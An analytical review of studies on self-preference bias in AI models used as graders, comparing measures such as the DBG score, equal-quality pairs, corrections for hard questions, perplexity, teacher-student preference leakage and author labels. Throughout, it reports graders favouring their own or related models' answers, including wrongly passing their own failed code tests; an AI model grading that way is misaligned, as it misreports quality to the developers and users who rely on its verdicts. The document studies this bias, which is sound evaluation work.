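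Checkable tasks also leave out much of what people use graders for, such as comparing essays or advice. Chen, Wei and colleagues expect the same pattern in these tasks, because the same model does the grading and even an essay contains facts that a reader can verify. That is plausible, but their experiments don't test it.

### The gap between a grader's score and a gold score

For open-ended answers, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replaced the answer key with a panel of three models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their measure, the DBG score, is the share of comparisons that the grader awards to its own answers minus the share that the panel awards to them. (The letters stand for the difference between the biased and the gold judge.)

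They derive it from a simple model of grading. Let δ be the true difference in quality between the grader's answer and the rival's, and let b be the bonus that the grader gives its own work. Then

probability of picking its own answer = σ(δ + b),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. An unbiased grader has b = 0 and picks the same answer with probability σ(δ). The DBG score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ) over all questions. In the example of 1,000 questions it is 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05.

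Subtracting the panel's score can reverse the conclusion about whether a model favours its own text. Qwen2.5-72B awarded itself 52.3% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 70B on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests to a chat assistant. Llama gave Qwen 50.0% on the same pairs, which makes Qwen look slightly biased towards itself. But the panel gave Qwen 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers.

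This measurement depends on the panel being right. If the panel wrongly prefers another model's answer, a grader that correctly chooses its own is counted as biased. On 100 AlpacaEval questions, people gave Llama 3.1 70B a win rate of 63% over Llama 3.1 8B, and the panel gave it 66%. However, people and the panel agreed on only 74% of individual questions, which is a kappa of about 0.43 if neither recorded ties.

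Even with perfect gold labels, the gap is a net figure that can conceal a good deal. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split it into two parts. Let a be the share of questions on which the grader's own answer is better. Let h be the average probability it gives its own answer when that answer is worse, and l the average probability when it is better. The grader then picks itself at a rate of a × l + (1 − a) × h. Subtracting a, the rate at which it deserves to win, leaves

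bias = (1 − a) × h − a × (1 − l).

The term before the minus sign is the credit the grader gives its own answers when they don't deserve to win, and the term after it is the credit it withholds when they do. Suppose the grader in the example gives its own answer an average probability of 0.9 when that answer deserves to win and 0.4 when it doesn't. It then picks its own answer at a rate of 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.75. The undeserved credit is 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12 and the withheld credit is 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the bias is 0.12 − 0.07 = 0.05.

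If the 0.9 fell to 0.83, the DBG score would show almost no bias, even though the grader would be exactly as generous to its own poor answers as before and worse at recognising its good ones.

The score has the opposite problem with weak graders. The model behind the score has terms for quality and bias but none for incompetence, so a grader that guesses can look heavily biased. If a model's answers deserve to win 8% of comparisons and it grades by tossing a coin, it will award itself 50% and get a DBG score of 42 points without favouring its own answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues paired Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with Llama 3.1 70B and found a DBG score of 41.7 points for the smallest, with half a billion parameters, and 2.1 points for the one with 14 billion. They conclude that larger models have less self-preference, but guessing alone could explain the smallest model's score.

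The same doubt affects some of the study's other results. When the team had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in one style, the DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the untuned Llama 3.1 8B (the version without chat training) and from 3.3 to 1.4 for its 70B counterpart. This suggests that graders respond to the style of their own text. But rewriting by a much stronger model could also have brought the weaker answers closer to the others in quality, which would lower the score of a grader that guesses. Style is the likelier explanation because the team found that rewriting changed the content very little, though clearer prose may count as better quality even when the content is the same.

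Chen, Wang and colleagues also found that training two different models on the same data reduced self-preference in both. Chat training did not in itself make the bias worse. Llama 3.1 8B's DBG score fell from 25.6 points before chat training to 0.2 after it. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, also showed the bias. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary version. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model of the same size, scored only 0.6, but the panel chose its answers in 92.4% of comparisons, so its score could not have exceeded 7.6.

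### Answers of equal quality

If two answers are equally good, a fair grader should pick its own about as often as the other. A grader that guesses will do the same, so small models won't look biased just because they are bad at grading. However, it is hard to find answers that are equally good.

Yang and colleagues collected answers from 20 models to 100 AlpacaEval questions and had two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score all 2,000 answers. The scores ran from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25 and covered relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. They treated two answers to the same question as equal if their average scores were no more than 0.25 apart. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended tying a bag of vinegar around a dirty showerhead, and their answers differed mainly in presentation.

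Each model then graded the pairs that contained one of its own answers, twice, with the order swapped. Yang and colleagues counted a self-choice only when the model picked its own answer both times. For a baseline, they took equal pairs by other models, named one answer in each pair as the target in advance, and counted how often the grader picked it in both orders. Self-preference is the self-choice rate minus this baseline. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, a self-preference of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in 19.3% and the target in 42.2%, a self-preference of −0.229, which shows a clear preference for other models' answers.

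The baseline is useful because graders differ greatly in how easily the order of the answers sways them. A grader that always picks the first answer never picks its own answer in both orders, and never picks the target in both orders either, so its score is zero. The baseline probably doesn't remove the effect of general tastes, for example for long answers or bullet points, though Yang and colleagues expect it to. Each outside pair can enter the baseline with either answer as the target, so on average the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the grader picked the same answer in both orders. A taste for bullet points would affect which answer won but leave the baseline unchanged. If the grader's own answers are full of bullet points, that taste will raise its self-choice rate and count as self-preference.

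The two scoring models are the method's weak point. Their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the tolerance, and the rank correlation between them was 0.658. Three human experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, and their groups agreed with the automated labels on 79.8% of pairs. That is a respectable result, because the researchers had chosen difficult pairs, but the experts and the labels still disagreed on one pair in five. Noise in the scores can also favour strong models. When a usually excellent model and a usually mediocre one get the same score on a question, the first was probably marked a little too low or the second a little too high. The stronger model's answer is then slightly better on average, so preferring it is partly justified.

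This can't explain the results as a whole, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote high-quality answers but had a strongly negative score. The two extreme scores also changed little when the researchers varied the tolerance from 0 to 0.75 points. LongCat's stayed between 0.27 and 0.34, and Claude's between −0.20 and −0.23.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether each model could grade at all. They showed it 100 pairs of answers in which one had scored at least 2.5 points higher than the other, and it had to judge at least 80 pairs correctly to pass. Thirteen models passed. Six of them favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three fell in between.

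| Models that passed the grading test | Correct out of 100 | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 87 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82 | +0.226 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 | +0.152 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 85 | +0.124 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 85 | +0.100 |
| Qwen3 235B | 86 | +0.090 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 85 | +0.035 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 82 | +0.024 |
| Kimi-Linear 48B | 85 | −0.043 |
| Kimi-Dev 72B | 84 | −0.117 |
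| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | −0.151 |
| Hunyuan A13B | 83 | −0.152 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | −0.229 |

The team concludes that capable models are not necessarily fairer, and the table supports that. Two DeepSeek models with identical marks on the test differ by 0.20 in self-preference, and the model with the best mark has the strongest bias. But the table gives little evidence about whether bias grows with ability. With 100 pairs per model, each mark has a margin of error of about seven points, so all 13 models could be equally good graders.

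The seven failures should also be interpreted with caution. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, both reasoning models, got 55 and 51 of the 100 easy pairs right, barely better than chance. The prompt told every model to reply with only a single letter. These two seem more likely to have had trouble with that format than to be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Another model's equally poor answer

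Pairs of equally good answers show whether a grader leans towards its own when either choice is acceptable. The serious errors happen when the grader picks its own answer even though it is worse, and the evaluator then has to separate favouritism from guessing and from shared mistakes. To do this, Roytburg and colleagues take a question on which the grader's answer was worse than a rival's, and have the grader compare the rival's answer with a third model's answer that was also worse than the rival's. If the grader is just as likely to pick the third model's answer over the rival's as it was to pick its own, authorship made no difference.

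In the running example, the grader's own answer has a 0.40 probability of winning when it doesn't deserve to. Suppose another model's equally poor answer would have a 0.35 probability. Then only 0.05 of the 0.40 is due to authorship. The grader's answer is poor on 300 of the 1,000 questions, so it gets 120 undeserved wins. Any equally poor answer would have got 105 of these, and the other 15 are due to authorship.

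Roytburg and colleagues applied this comparison to four earlier studies, using 9 datasets, 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. The studies were those by Chen, Wei and colleagues; Chen, Wang and colleagues; Panickssery and colleagues, who experimented with news summaries; and Mahbub and Feng, who experimented with reworded answers. The results for three graders on AlpacaEval show how much this comparison can change the findings.

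| Grader | Probability given to its own poorer answer | Probability given to another model's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 points |

Before the correction, Qwen2.5-7B looks more biased than Qwen2.5-32B. After it, the order is reversed. The smaller model makes more mistakes of every kind, while more than half of the larger one's generosity to its own poor answers depends on having written them. (The paper prints 37.6 and 4.9 side by side as an original and an updated rate, which makes the 4.9 look like a corrected rate. It is a difference, and for some graders it is negative.)

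The same thing happened in programming. Qwen2.5-3B gave its own faulty code the highest probability of the 11 graders, 50.1%, but it gave other models' faulty code just as high a probability. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own faulty code only 25.8%, yet it had the largest difference between its own and other models' faulty code, 10.3 points.

Authorship mattered much more on some tasks than others. The difference was statistically significant for only 2 of 11 graders on MATH500, but for 7 on MMLU. On the news summaries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave their own poorer summaries a probability about 20 points lower than they gave other models' poorer summaries, the opposite of what the original study had found. But GPT-5.2 supplied the gold labels for those summaries, so the result depends on how GPT-5.2 judged them.

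In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg and colleagues summarise their results with a figure of 89.6%, but they describe it in several ways. In the abstract of the final text, it is the amount by which correcting the flaw could reduce measurement error. In the introduction, it is the average share of measured self-preference that comes from the grader's uncertainty. In the abstract on the conference's page for the paper, they describe the surviving half of the findings as "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which a reader could take to mean nearly the opposite. In the lay summary on the same page, it is the share of reported instances that show no true self-preference.

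For each combination of grader and dataset in the paper's main results, the team calculated how far the difference falls below the original probability, as a percentage. For Qwen2.5-7B on AlpacaEval, for example, 4.9 is 87% lower than 37.6. The simple average of these percentages over 50 combinations, leaving out the news summaries, is 89.6%. This is an average relative reduction, so it can't be read as a share of instances or verdicts. A combination based on 20 questions counts as much as one based on more than 2,000, and a negative difference counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Capping those reductions at 100% lowers the average to about 85%.

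Even so, the reduction is large, partly because the baseline counts even random choices as self-preference. A grader choosing at random would give its own poorer answers a probability of 50%, all of which would count as "measured self-preference". The absolute figures are easier to interpret. Across the 50 combinations, graders gave their own poorer answers an average probability of about 39%, roughly 5 points more than they gave other models' poorer answers. With the news summaries included, about 28 of 54 combinations showed a significant preference for the grader's own text, which the paper reports as 51%.

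The method assumes that the substitute answer is as poor as the grader's own, but it only ensures that both lost to the same rival, so one may contain a slip while the other is nonsense. On average the matching seems to work, since the win rates of graders and their substitutes had a correlation of 0.85. The grader might also prefer its own wrong answer because it judges that answer correct, while the substitute is wrong in some other way. In a separate check, Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the grader. The difference fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B and stayed at about 12 for Qwen2.5-32B. The averages in this check don't match the main results closely, so it is only suggestive, but a shared mistake doesn't seem to explain the whole difference.

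Chen, Wei and colleagues reported that graders picked their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning first, and least often when they reasoned at length. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with five graders and called the benefit inconsistent, but in their tables the difference due to authorship was smaller with reasoning in 11 of 15 combinations of grader and task. Three of the four exceptions were on MATH500. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers slightly more probability when it reasoned (68.2% instead of 65.4%), but the difference due to authorship fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points. The comparison is rough because the two sets of runs used different numbers of questions.

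### Deserved, noisy or real

The conclusions of these studies conflict less than they appear to, because each describes a share of a different total. One is that self-preference is largely deserved, another that it is largely noise on hard questions, and a third that it is real and does not fade as models improve. In the running example, the grader picks itself 750 times and deserves to win 630 of those, so 84% of its self-choices are deserved. Of the other 120, 105 are errors it would also have made in favour of another model, so 88% of its undeserved self-choices are noise. The remaining 15 are real self-preference.

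The dispute about size is similar. Suppose a stronger grader writes the better answer to 900 of 1,000 questions. It gives its own answer a probability of 0.95 when that answer is better and 0.60 when it is worse. It gives an equally poor answer from another model a probability of 0.40.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Weaker grader | Stronger grader |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer deserves to win | 700 | 900 |
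| Grader picks its own answer | 750 | 915 |
| Deserved self-choices | 630 | 855 |
| Undeserved self-choices | 120 | 60 |
| Undeserved and due to authorship | 15 | 20 |
| Net gap (DBG score) | 5 points | 1.5 points |
| Probability given to own poorer answer | 40% | 60% |
| Excess over another model's poorer answer | 5 points | 20 points |

The stronger grader has a smaller DBG score because it makes fewer mistakes overall. But it is more likely than the weaker grader to pick its own answer when that answer is worse, and much more of that tendency is due to authorship. Someone could therefore truthfully report that self-preference falls or rises with ability, depending on the measure.

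Something like this happened with real models. Roytburg and colleagues reused the answers and gold labels from *Beyond the Surface*, so both measures exist for the same Qwen2.5 models, compared with Llama 3.1 70B on AlpacaEval.

| Grader | DBG score | Probability given to own poorer answer | Excess over another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 41.7 points | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.1 points | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
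| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.6 points | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model's very large DBG score came almost entirely from guessing. The larger models had small net scores but clearly preferred their own poor answers to other models' poor answers. On MMLU this excess preference rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B to 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and then 19.3 for Qwen2.5-72B. A grader that guesses can't show much favouritism even if it has some, so part of this rise may reflect the larger models' ability to tell answers apart. The practical effect is the same either way, because people would choose the larger models as graders.

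Some results remain hard to reconcile. Llama 3.3 70B preferred other models' answers in the equal-quality test, with a score of −0.151. On its own wrong answers to MMLU questions, it showed an excess of 23.3 points in its own favour, the largest of the 11 graders, but on MATH500 the figure was −3.8. The equal-quality test uses everyday requests with two good answers, while the other two use exam questions with one wrong answer. Self-preference therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the grader, and a model's published score on one task is weak evidence of how it will behave on another. All the graders in these studies date from 2025 or earlier.

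The right measure depends on the decision an evaluator has to make. For a leaderboard, the net gap matters whatever its cause, because a grader that guesses can lift its own weak model from 8% to 50% and distort the ranking without any favouritism. To decide what to do about the gap, an evaluator also needs to know how the grader treats other models' poor answers. If the errors come from guessing, switching to an unrelated but equally skilled grader won't reduce them.

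Someone who already has gold labels for a grader's answers and a rival's can add this comparison by labelling a third model's answers to the same questions. Getting enough questions may be harder than the extra labelling. If the difference between the two probabilities varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.25, estimating its average to within 5 percentage points takes about 100 questions that the grader answered poorly. The weaker grader in the example would need to answer about 330 questions to produce that many poor answers, and the stronger one would need to answer 1,000. On MATH500, the result for Qwen2.5-72B is based on about 20 poorly answered questions.

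## Why graders favour familiar text

In the running example, the grader gave its own poor answers 15 wins that another model's equally poor answers would not have got. The prompt didn't identify which answers were its own, so something in the text must have caused the preference. The grader may recognise its own work, overrate any text it finds predictable, or share training with the model that wrote the answer. When a prompt does name an author, the grader may also react to the name. More than one of these explanations can be true at once.

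### Recognising its own work

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested the first explanation with news summaries. They took 1,000 articles from each of two collections with human-written summaries, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise the same articles. They then gave each model pairs of summaries that included one of its own. In one test the model had to pick the summary it had written, and in another it had to pick the better one. They showed every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

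GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. The other two models did worse, and Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people. When the models saw one summary at a time, only GPT-4 showed any real ability to recognise its own, though it rarely labelled a summary as its own, even when it was.

To see whether changing this ability also changed preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries on 500 articles and tested them on the other 500. Both reached more than 90% accuracy. Across the different versions of the models, preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with the ability to recognise them. Models trained on one collection showed the same effect on the other. This is what should happen if recognition causes self-preference, because the summaries stayed the same and only the ability to recognise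 them changed.

Panickssery and colleagues note that the correlation doesn't prove causation. They ruled out one alternative explanation, that the trained models wrote better summaries, by checking that graders didn't prefer the new summaries to the old ones. They also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and trained some to answer "1" every time or to answer at random. The results for all these models fell on the same line, which they took as a sign that the training procedure had not distorted the relationship.

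That straight line could appear even if recognition had no influence on preference, because the training tasks and both tests had the same format, with two summaries and a reply of "1" or "2". A model trained to pick the longer summary may keep doing so whatever the question is, and it will then get the same score for recognition as for preference. A model trained to pick its own summary may likewise keep picking it when the question changes to quality. A model that always answers "1" will score 50% on both tests once the two orders are averaged.

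The link also appeared in the models before training, where this objection doesn't apply. The more confident the original GPT-3.5 was that it had written a summary, the more confident it tended to be that the summary was better, with a rank correlation of 0.41 on XSUM. But a third factor could explain the correlation. If a model answers "I wrote this" and "this is better" whenever a text is easy to predict, the two answers will go together without either causing the other.

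The experiment also had no gold labels for quality, and the later correction for hard questions reversed its finding for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model's ability to recognise its own text seems to depend on the task. Panickssery and colleagues cite a 2023 test with short fables in which GPT-4 identified its own work less than half the time.

### Text that a model finds predictable

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a particular model. If the model gives the n tokens of a text probabilities of p₁ to pₙ in turn, then

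perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Take the sentences "The train was late" and "The train was tardy", and count each word as one token. Suppose a model gives the first three words probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.4, and then gives "late" 0.25 and "tardy" 0.00025. The first sentence has a perplexity of 0.001^(−1/4), or about 5.6. The second has a perplexity of 0.000001^(−1/4), or about 32. The sentences mean the same thing, but the second is much less probable under this model. A model trained mainly on old school reports might give "tardy" a higher probability than "late", so the same text can have a different perplexity for each grader.

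A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model generates it from tokens to which it assigns high probability. If graders simply overrate predictable text, they will seem to favour their own. They should then overrate another writer's text just as much when it is equally predictable, which would not be expected if the bias came from graders recognising their own text.

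Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether models favour predictable text, using 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena. For six open models, they calculated the perplexity of both answers in each conversation, which measures how unpredictable the text is to the model. They then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity and compared each model's choices with the human votes. Four of the six models (two sizes of Vicuna, Koala and a model from the OpenAssistant project) favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. The human comparison was needed because clear writing may be both predictable and good.

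They then separated the pairs that contained one of the grader's own answers from those that did not. When the difference in perplexity was the same, four of the six models, all but Dolly and StableLM, chose their own answer about as often as they chose another model's. Every model also assigned lower perplexity on average to its own answers than to the others' answers. So for most of these graders, predictability could explain self-preference even if they did not recognise their own answers.

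The evidence is weaker for the graders people use now. The six models date from 2023, and most were poor graders. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured predictable answers more than people did, but the data contained none of their own answers, so the more telling comparison, between their own answers and others', was impossible. Perplexity was unavailable for GPT-4, the model with the strongest self-preference in the study. The researchers also did not vary perplexity themselves, so something that accompanies predictability, such as a conventional layout, may have influenced the graders.

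Even the size of GPT-4's self-preference is uncertain. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of people's votes when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% when they preferred the other answer. Wataoka and colleagues report the difference, 0.520, as its bias. In the terms used earlier, this is sensitivity minus specificity, with "own answer is better" as the positive class. However, people voted for GPT-4 in 88% of these pairs, so mistaken votes make up a large share of the votes against it. If GPT-4's answer were really better in 95% of pairs and one vote in ten were wrong, a perfect grader would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and 32% of the votes against it. Its bias by this measure would be 0.67, even though it favoured neither side.

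An example from Wataoka and colleagues suggests that familiarity can go beyond wording. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave a list, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the objects around the user. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that an advanced model may favour answers that follow the policies it was trained to follow, such as stating its limits first. If so, even a complete rewording would leave the preference in place, as long as it kept the disclaimer.

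Graders may also overrate the style of language models in general. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, an online account of training a model to grade critiques of arguments, the untrained grader gave a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29% of worthless critiques by models but only 10% of equally worthless ones by people. Fluent, confident prose is one possible reason. Another is that the model-written critiques had passed a filter that used grader models, so the collection probably contained more of the bad critiques that such graders overrate.

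### Text from a related model

Developers often train a new model (the student) on the answers of an existing one (the teacher), then use the teacher to grade the student. The teacher has no text of its own to recognise in the student's answers, but the student may have picked up its habits. If shared training causes favouritism, the teacher should favour its student, and the effect should weaken as the two models become more distantly related.

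Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage* with three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, which each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers, starting from versions with no chat training so that no earlier teacher could affect the results. The teachers then graded the students' answers against each other.

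Their measure compares how two graders treat the same student. If a student wins a share a of its comparisons when its own teacher grades and a share b when the rival's teacher grades, its score is

(a − b) / (a + b).

The paper's version of this is longer but equivalent. The preference leakage score is the average for the two students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student 62% of wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 38%. The score for GPT-4o's student is then 0.24, and so is the score for Gemini's student if there are no ties. A leakage score of 24% therefore means that changing the grader moves the result by about 24 percentage points when the students are otherwise evenly matched.

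Li and colleagues studied Mistral models trained on answers from GPT-4o or Gemini, and varied how the grader was related to the model that supplied those answers.

| Grader's relation to the model that supplied the answers | Leakage on Arena-Hard | Leakage on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Supplier is the grader's student, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
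| Supplier is the grader's student, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a student of GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the training answers for a new student, which the original teacher then graded. The teacher's preference barely weakened. In the fourth row, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced the teachers as graders, and the effect fell by more than half. It almost disappeared in the last row, where GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were the graders. But these older models are also weaker graders, and guessing more often can hide favouritism, so the drop may overstate how quickly family preference fades.

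In the main results, leakage scores for pairs that included Gemini ran from 16.4% to 27.9%, but the pair of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 scored only −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students. If every teacher favoured its own student, this pair should also have a clearly positive score. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, or Gemini may account for most of the effect. The score is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because it would be positive even if GPT-4o judged every pair correctly and only Gemini was biased.

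Unlike this test, *Play Favorites* (2025) has gold labels from experts, who rated answers by nine models to almost 600 prompts on six criteria. The same models also graded the answers. The researchers found that models overrated both their own answers and those of related models, even after allowing for some graders being more generous than others.

Li and colleagues also asked the teachers to identify their students' answers. Their accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, no better than guessing, although a small classifier trained for the job correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Deliberate recognition is therefore an unlikely cause of the teachers' preference, though a grader might still use the same clues as the classifier without being able to report them.

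Part of the preference seems to come from style. With Gemini 2.0 replacing the retired Gemini 1.5, leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. Training a student to copy a teacher's answers also seems to pass on much more than training it on the teacher's choices. Leakage was 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers by a student that had learned from human-written examples, and −2.7% when an untrained student only saw four of a teacher's answers in its prompt.

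The findings on shared training fit the familiarity explanation well, since a student that imitates its teacher will write text that is predictable to the teacher. They also fit an earlier result by Chen, Wang and colleagues, that training two models on the same data reduced self-preference in both. If each model's text becomes familiar to the other, familiarity should no longer give either model much of a preference for its own text.

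Related models also tend to share mistakes, apart from any similarity in style. A grader that repeats its own mistake prefers any answer that contains it, and a related model is more likely than an unrelated one to have written such an answer. The Decoder describes research that used a measure called CAPA to compare models' errors and found that graders tend to favour models whose errors resemble their own. This favouritism should be strongest when both models are wrong in the same way, and should persist when the style changes.

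### When the prompt names the author

If the fourth explanation is right, a verdict should change when the stated author changes and the text does not. Panickssery and colleagues tested this by labelling each summary with its source and then swapping the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. The labels had no clear effect on CNN/DailyMail or when Llama 2 was the grader.

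When text carries a real model name, a grader may also react to that model's reputation. In an earlier experiment by Saraf and colleagues, a "Claude" label raised scores from all three graders, not just Claude, and a "Gemini" label lowered them. As a result, Claude seemed to favour itself and Gemini to do the opposite, although both may simply have preferred the Claude name.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided names and almost eliminated differences in writing style. They gave ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a list of 200 one-sentence story elements. Each model picked 20 as the most useful for a story, and did this 30 times. The models then graded all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other criteria. Every selection used the same prewritten sentences,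 so no grader could see its own phrasing. A simple classifier could still identify the model from its choices 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest lead, 1.09 points, but most other graders also rated its selections highly. After correcting for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each grader, and leaving out two graders that gave nearly everything the same marks, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. Graders differed from each other, so an average near zero doesn't mean each one was neutral.

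The label test used pairs of selections that a grader had scored almost equally, one made by the grader itself and one by another model. The prompt labelled each as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and the label was true in half the cases. The average scores were as follows.

| | Labelled as the grader's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Grader made the selection | 4.92 | 4.50 |
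| Another model made it | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label shifted scores by about 0.43 points, and the real author made almost no difference. All ten graders scored selections higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label. Compared with the unlabelled scores, six graders raised the "own" scores and lowered the "other" scores. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro clearly raised only the "own" scores, and GPT-5.5 clearly lowered only the "other" scores. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered the "other" scores more.

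A second test used 90 research proposals that the same models had written and another model had put into a common style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12, so it doesn't simply make a grader more generous. The label may affect scores because the words "your own" call up what the model has learned to expect of text by a language model like itself, rather than because the model favours its own work. The prompt stated the label outright at the start, and Chae and colleagues acknowledge that most real grading systems don't provide one.

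The graders' overall leniency affected scores much more than labels or authorship did. For other models' selections, Claude Opus 4.7 gave an average of 3.50 and Mistral Large 3 gave 6.02, although they were grading nearly the same material. That gap of 2.5 points is almost six times the label effect. It doesn't affect a ranking if one grader marks everything. But if each developer reports scores from its own model, the developer with the most lenient grader will come out ahead even if no grader favours itself.

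### Separating familiarity from recognition

Chae and colleagues argue that their unlabelled test counts against familiarity as a cause of bias, because a model's own selections should be the most familiar to it, yet the graders did not prefer them. But perplexity depends heavily on wording, and the experiment gave every selection the same sentences in random order. The researchers didn't measure perplexity, so it isn't clear that the graders found their own selections more predictable. If they didn't, familiarity would also predict no preference. The label effect shows that familiarity can't be the only cause of bias, but familiarity could still contribute when a grader reads ordinary prose.

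A better test would separate familiarity from authorship, which normally go together. The evaluator would need some answers by the grader to which the grader assigns low probability, and some equally good answers by other writers to which it assigns high probability. The first kind is easy to produce by making the grader choose less likely words. If familiarity is the cause, the grader should prefer the high-probability answers whoever wrote them. If recognition is the cause, it should prefer its own answers, but only those it can identify as its own, so the evaluator would also have to ask it which answers it wrote. Wataoka and colleagues compared answers of similar perplexity but did not test recognition, while Panickssery and colleagues changed recognition without measuring perplexity.

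Changing the text alone can't show whether a grader favours its own writing because the style is recognisable or because the wording is predictable, since most changes affect both. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, which fits either explanation. But self-preference came back when they removed the differences in style more thoroughly, and neither explanation accounts for that well. Once two answers are written alike, they differ mainly in content, and a grader may still prefer the content that it would have produced itself.

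Whether graders favour text because they recognise it as their own or because its style is familiar affects what an evaluator should do. Hiding the author's name is easy and removes the effect of labels, but the style remains visible because it is part of the answer. Li and colleagues' graders saw no names and could not identify their student models, but favoured them anyway. Recognition would benefit only the grader's own model, while familiarity would also benefit related models and perhaps people who use the same model to polish their essays. A test for self-preference alone would miss those other beneficiaries.

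## Choosing and arranging graders to limit self-preference

To reduce self-preference further than hiding names can, someone setting up a grader has to change the question, the grader or the text itself.

### Yes-or-no criteria

Rubric grading should leave little room for favouritism, since its criteria can be as clear-cut as whether an answer contains a comma. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria that a computer can check. The criteria came from 541 prompts in IFEval, a benchmark of instructions such as "no commas", and 177 programming problems in LiveCodeBench, whose 5,685 tests each served as one criterion. Twelve models wrote answers, and the same twelve judged whether each answer met each criterion.

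Their measure uses only the criteria that an answer failed. It divides the rate at which a grader wrongly passes its own failures by its average rate for models from other families, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Five of the graders had the following results on LiveCodeBench.

| Grader | Correct verdicts | Own failed tests wrongly passed | Other families' failed tests wrongly passed | Ratio |
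|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
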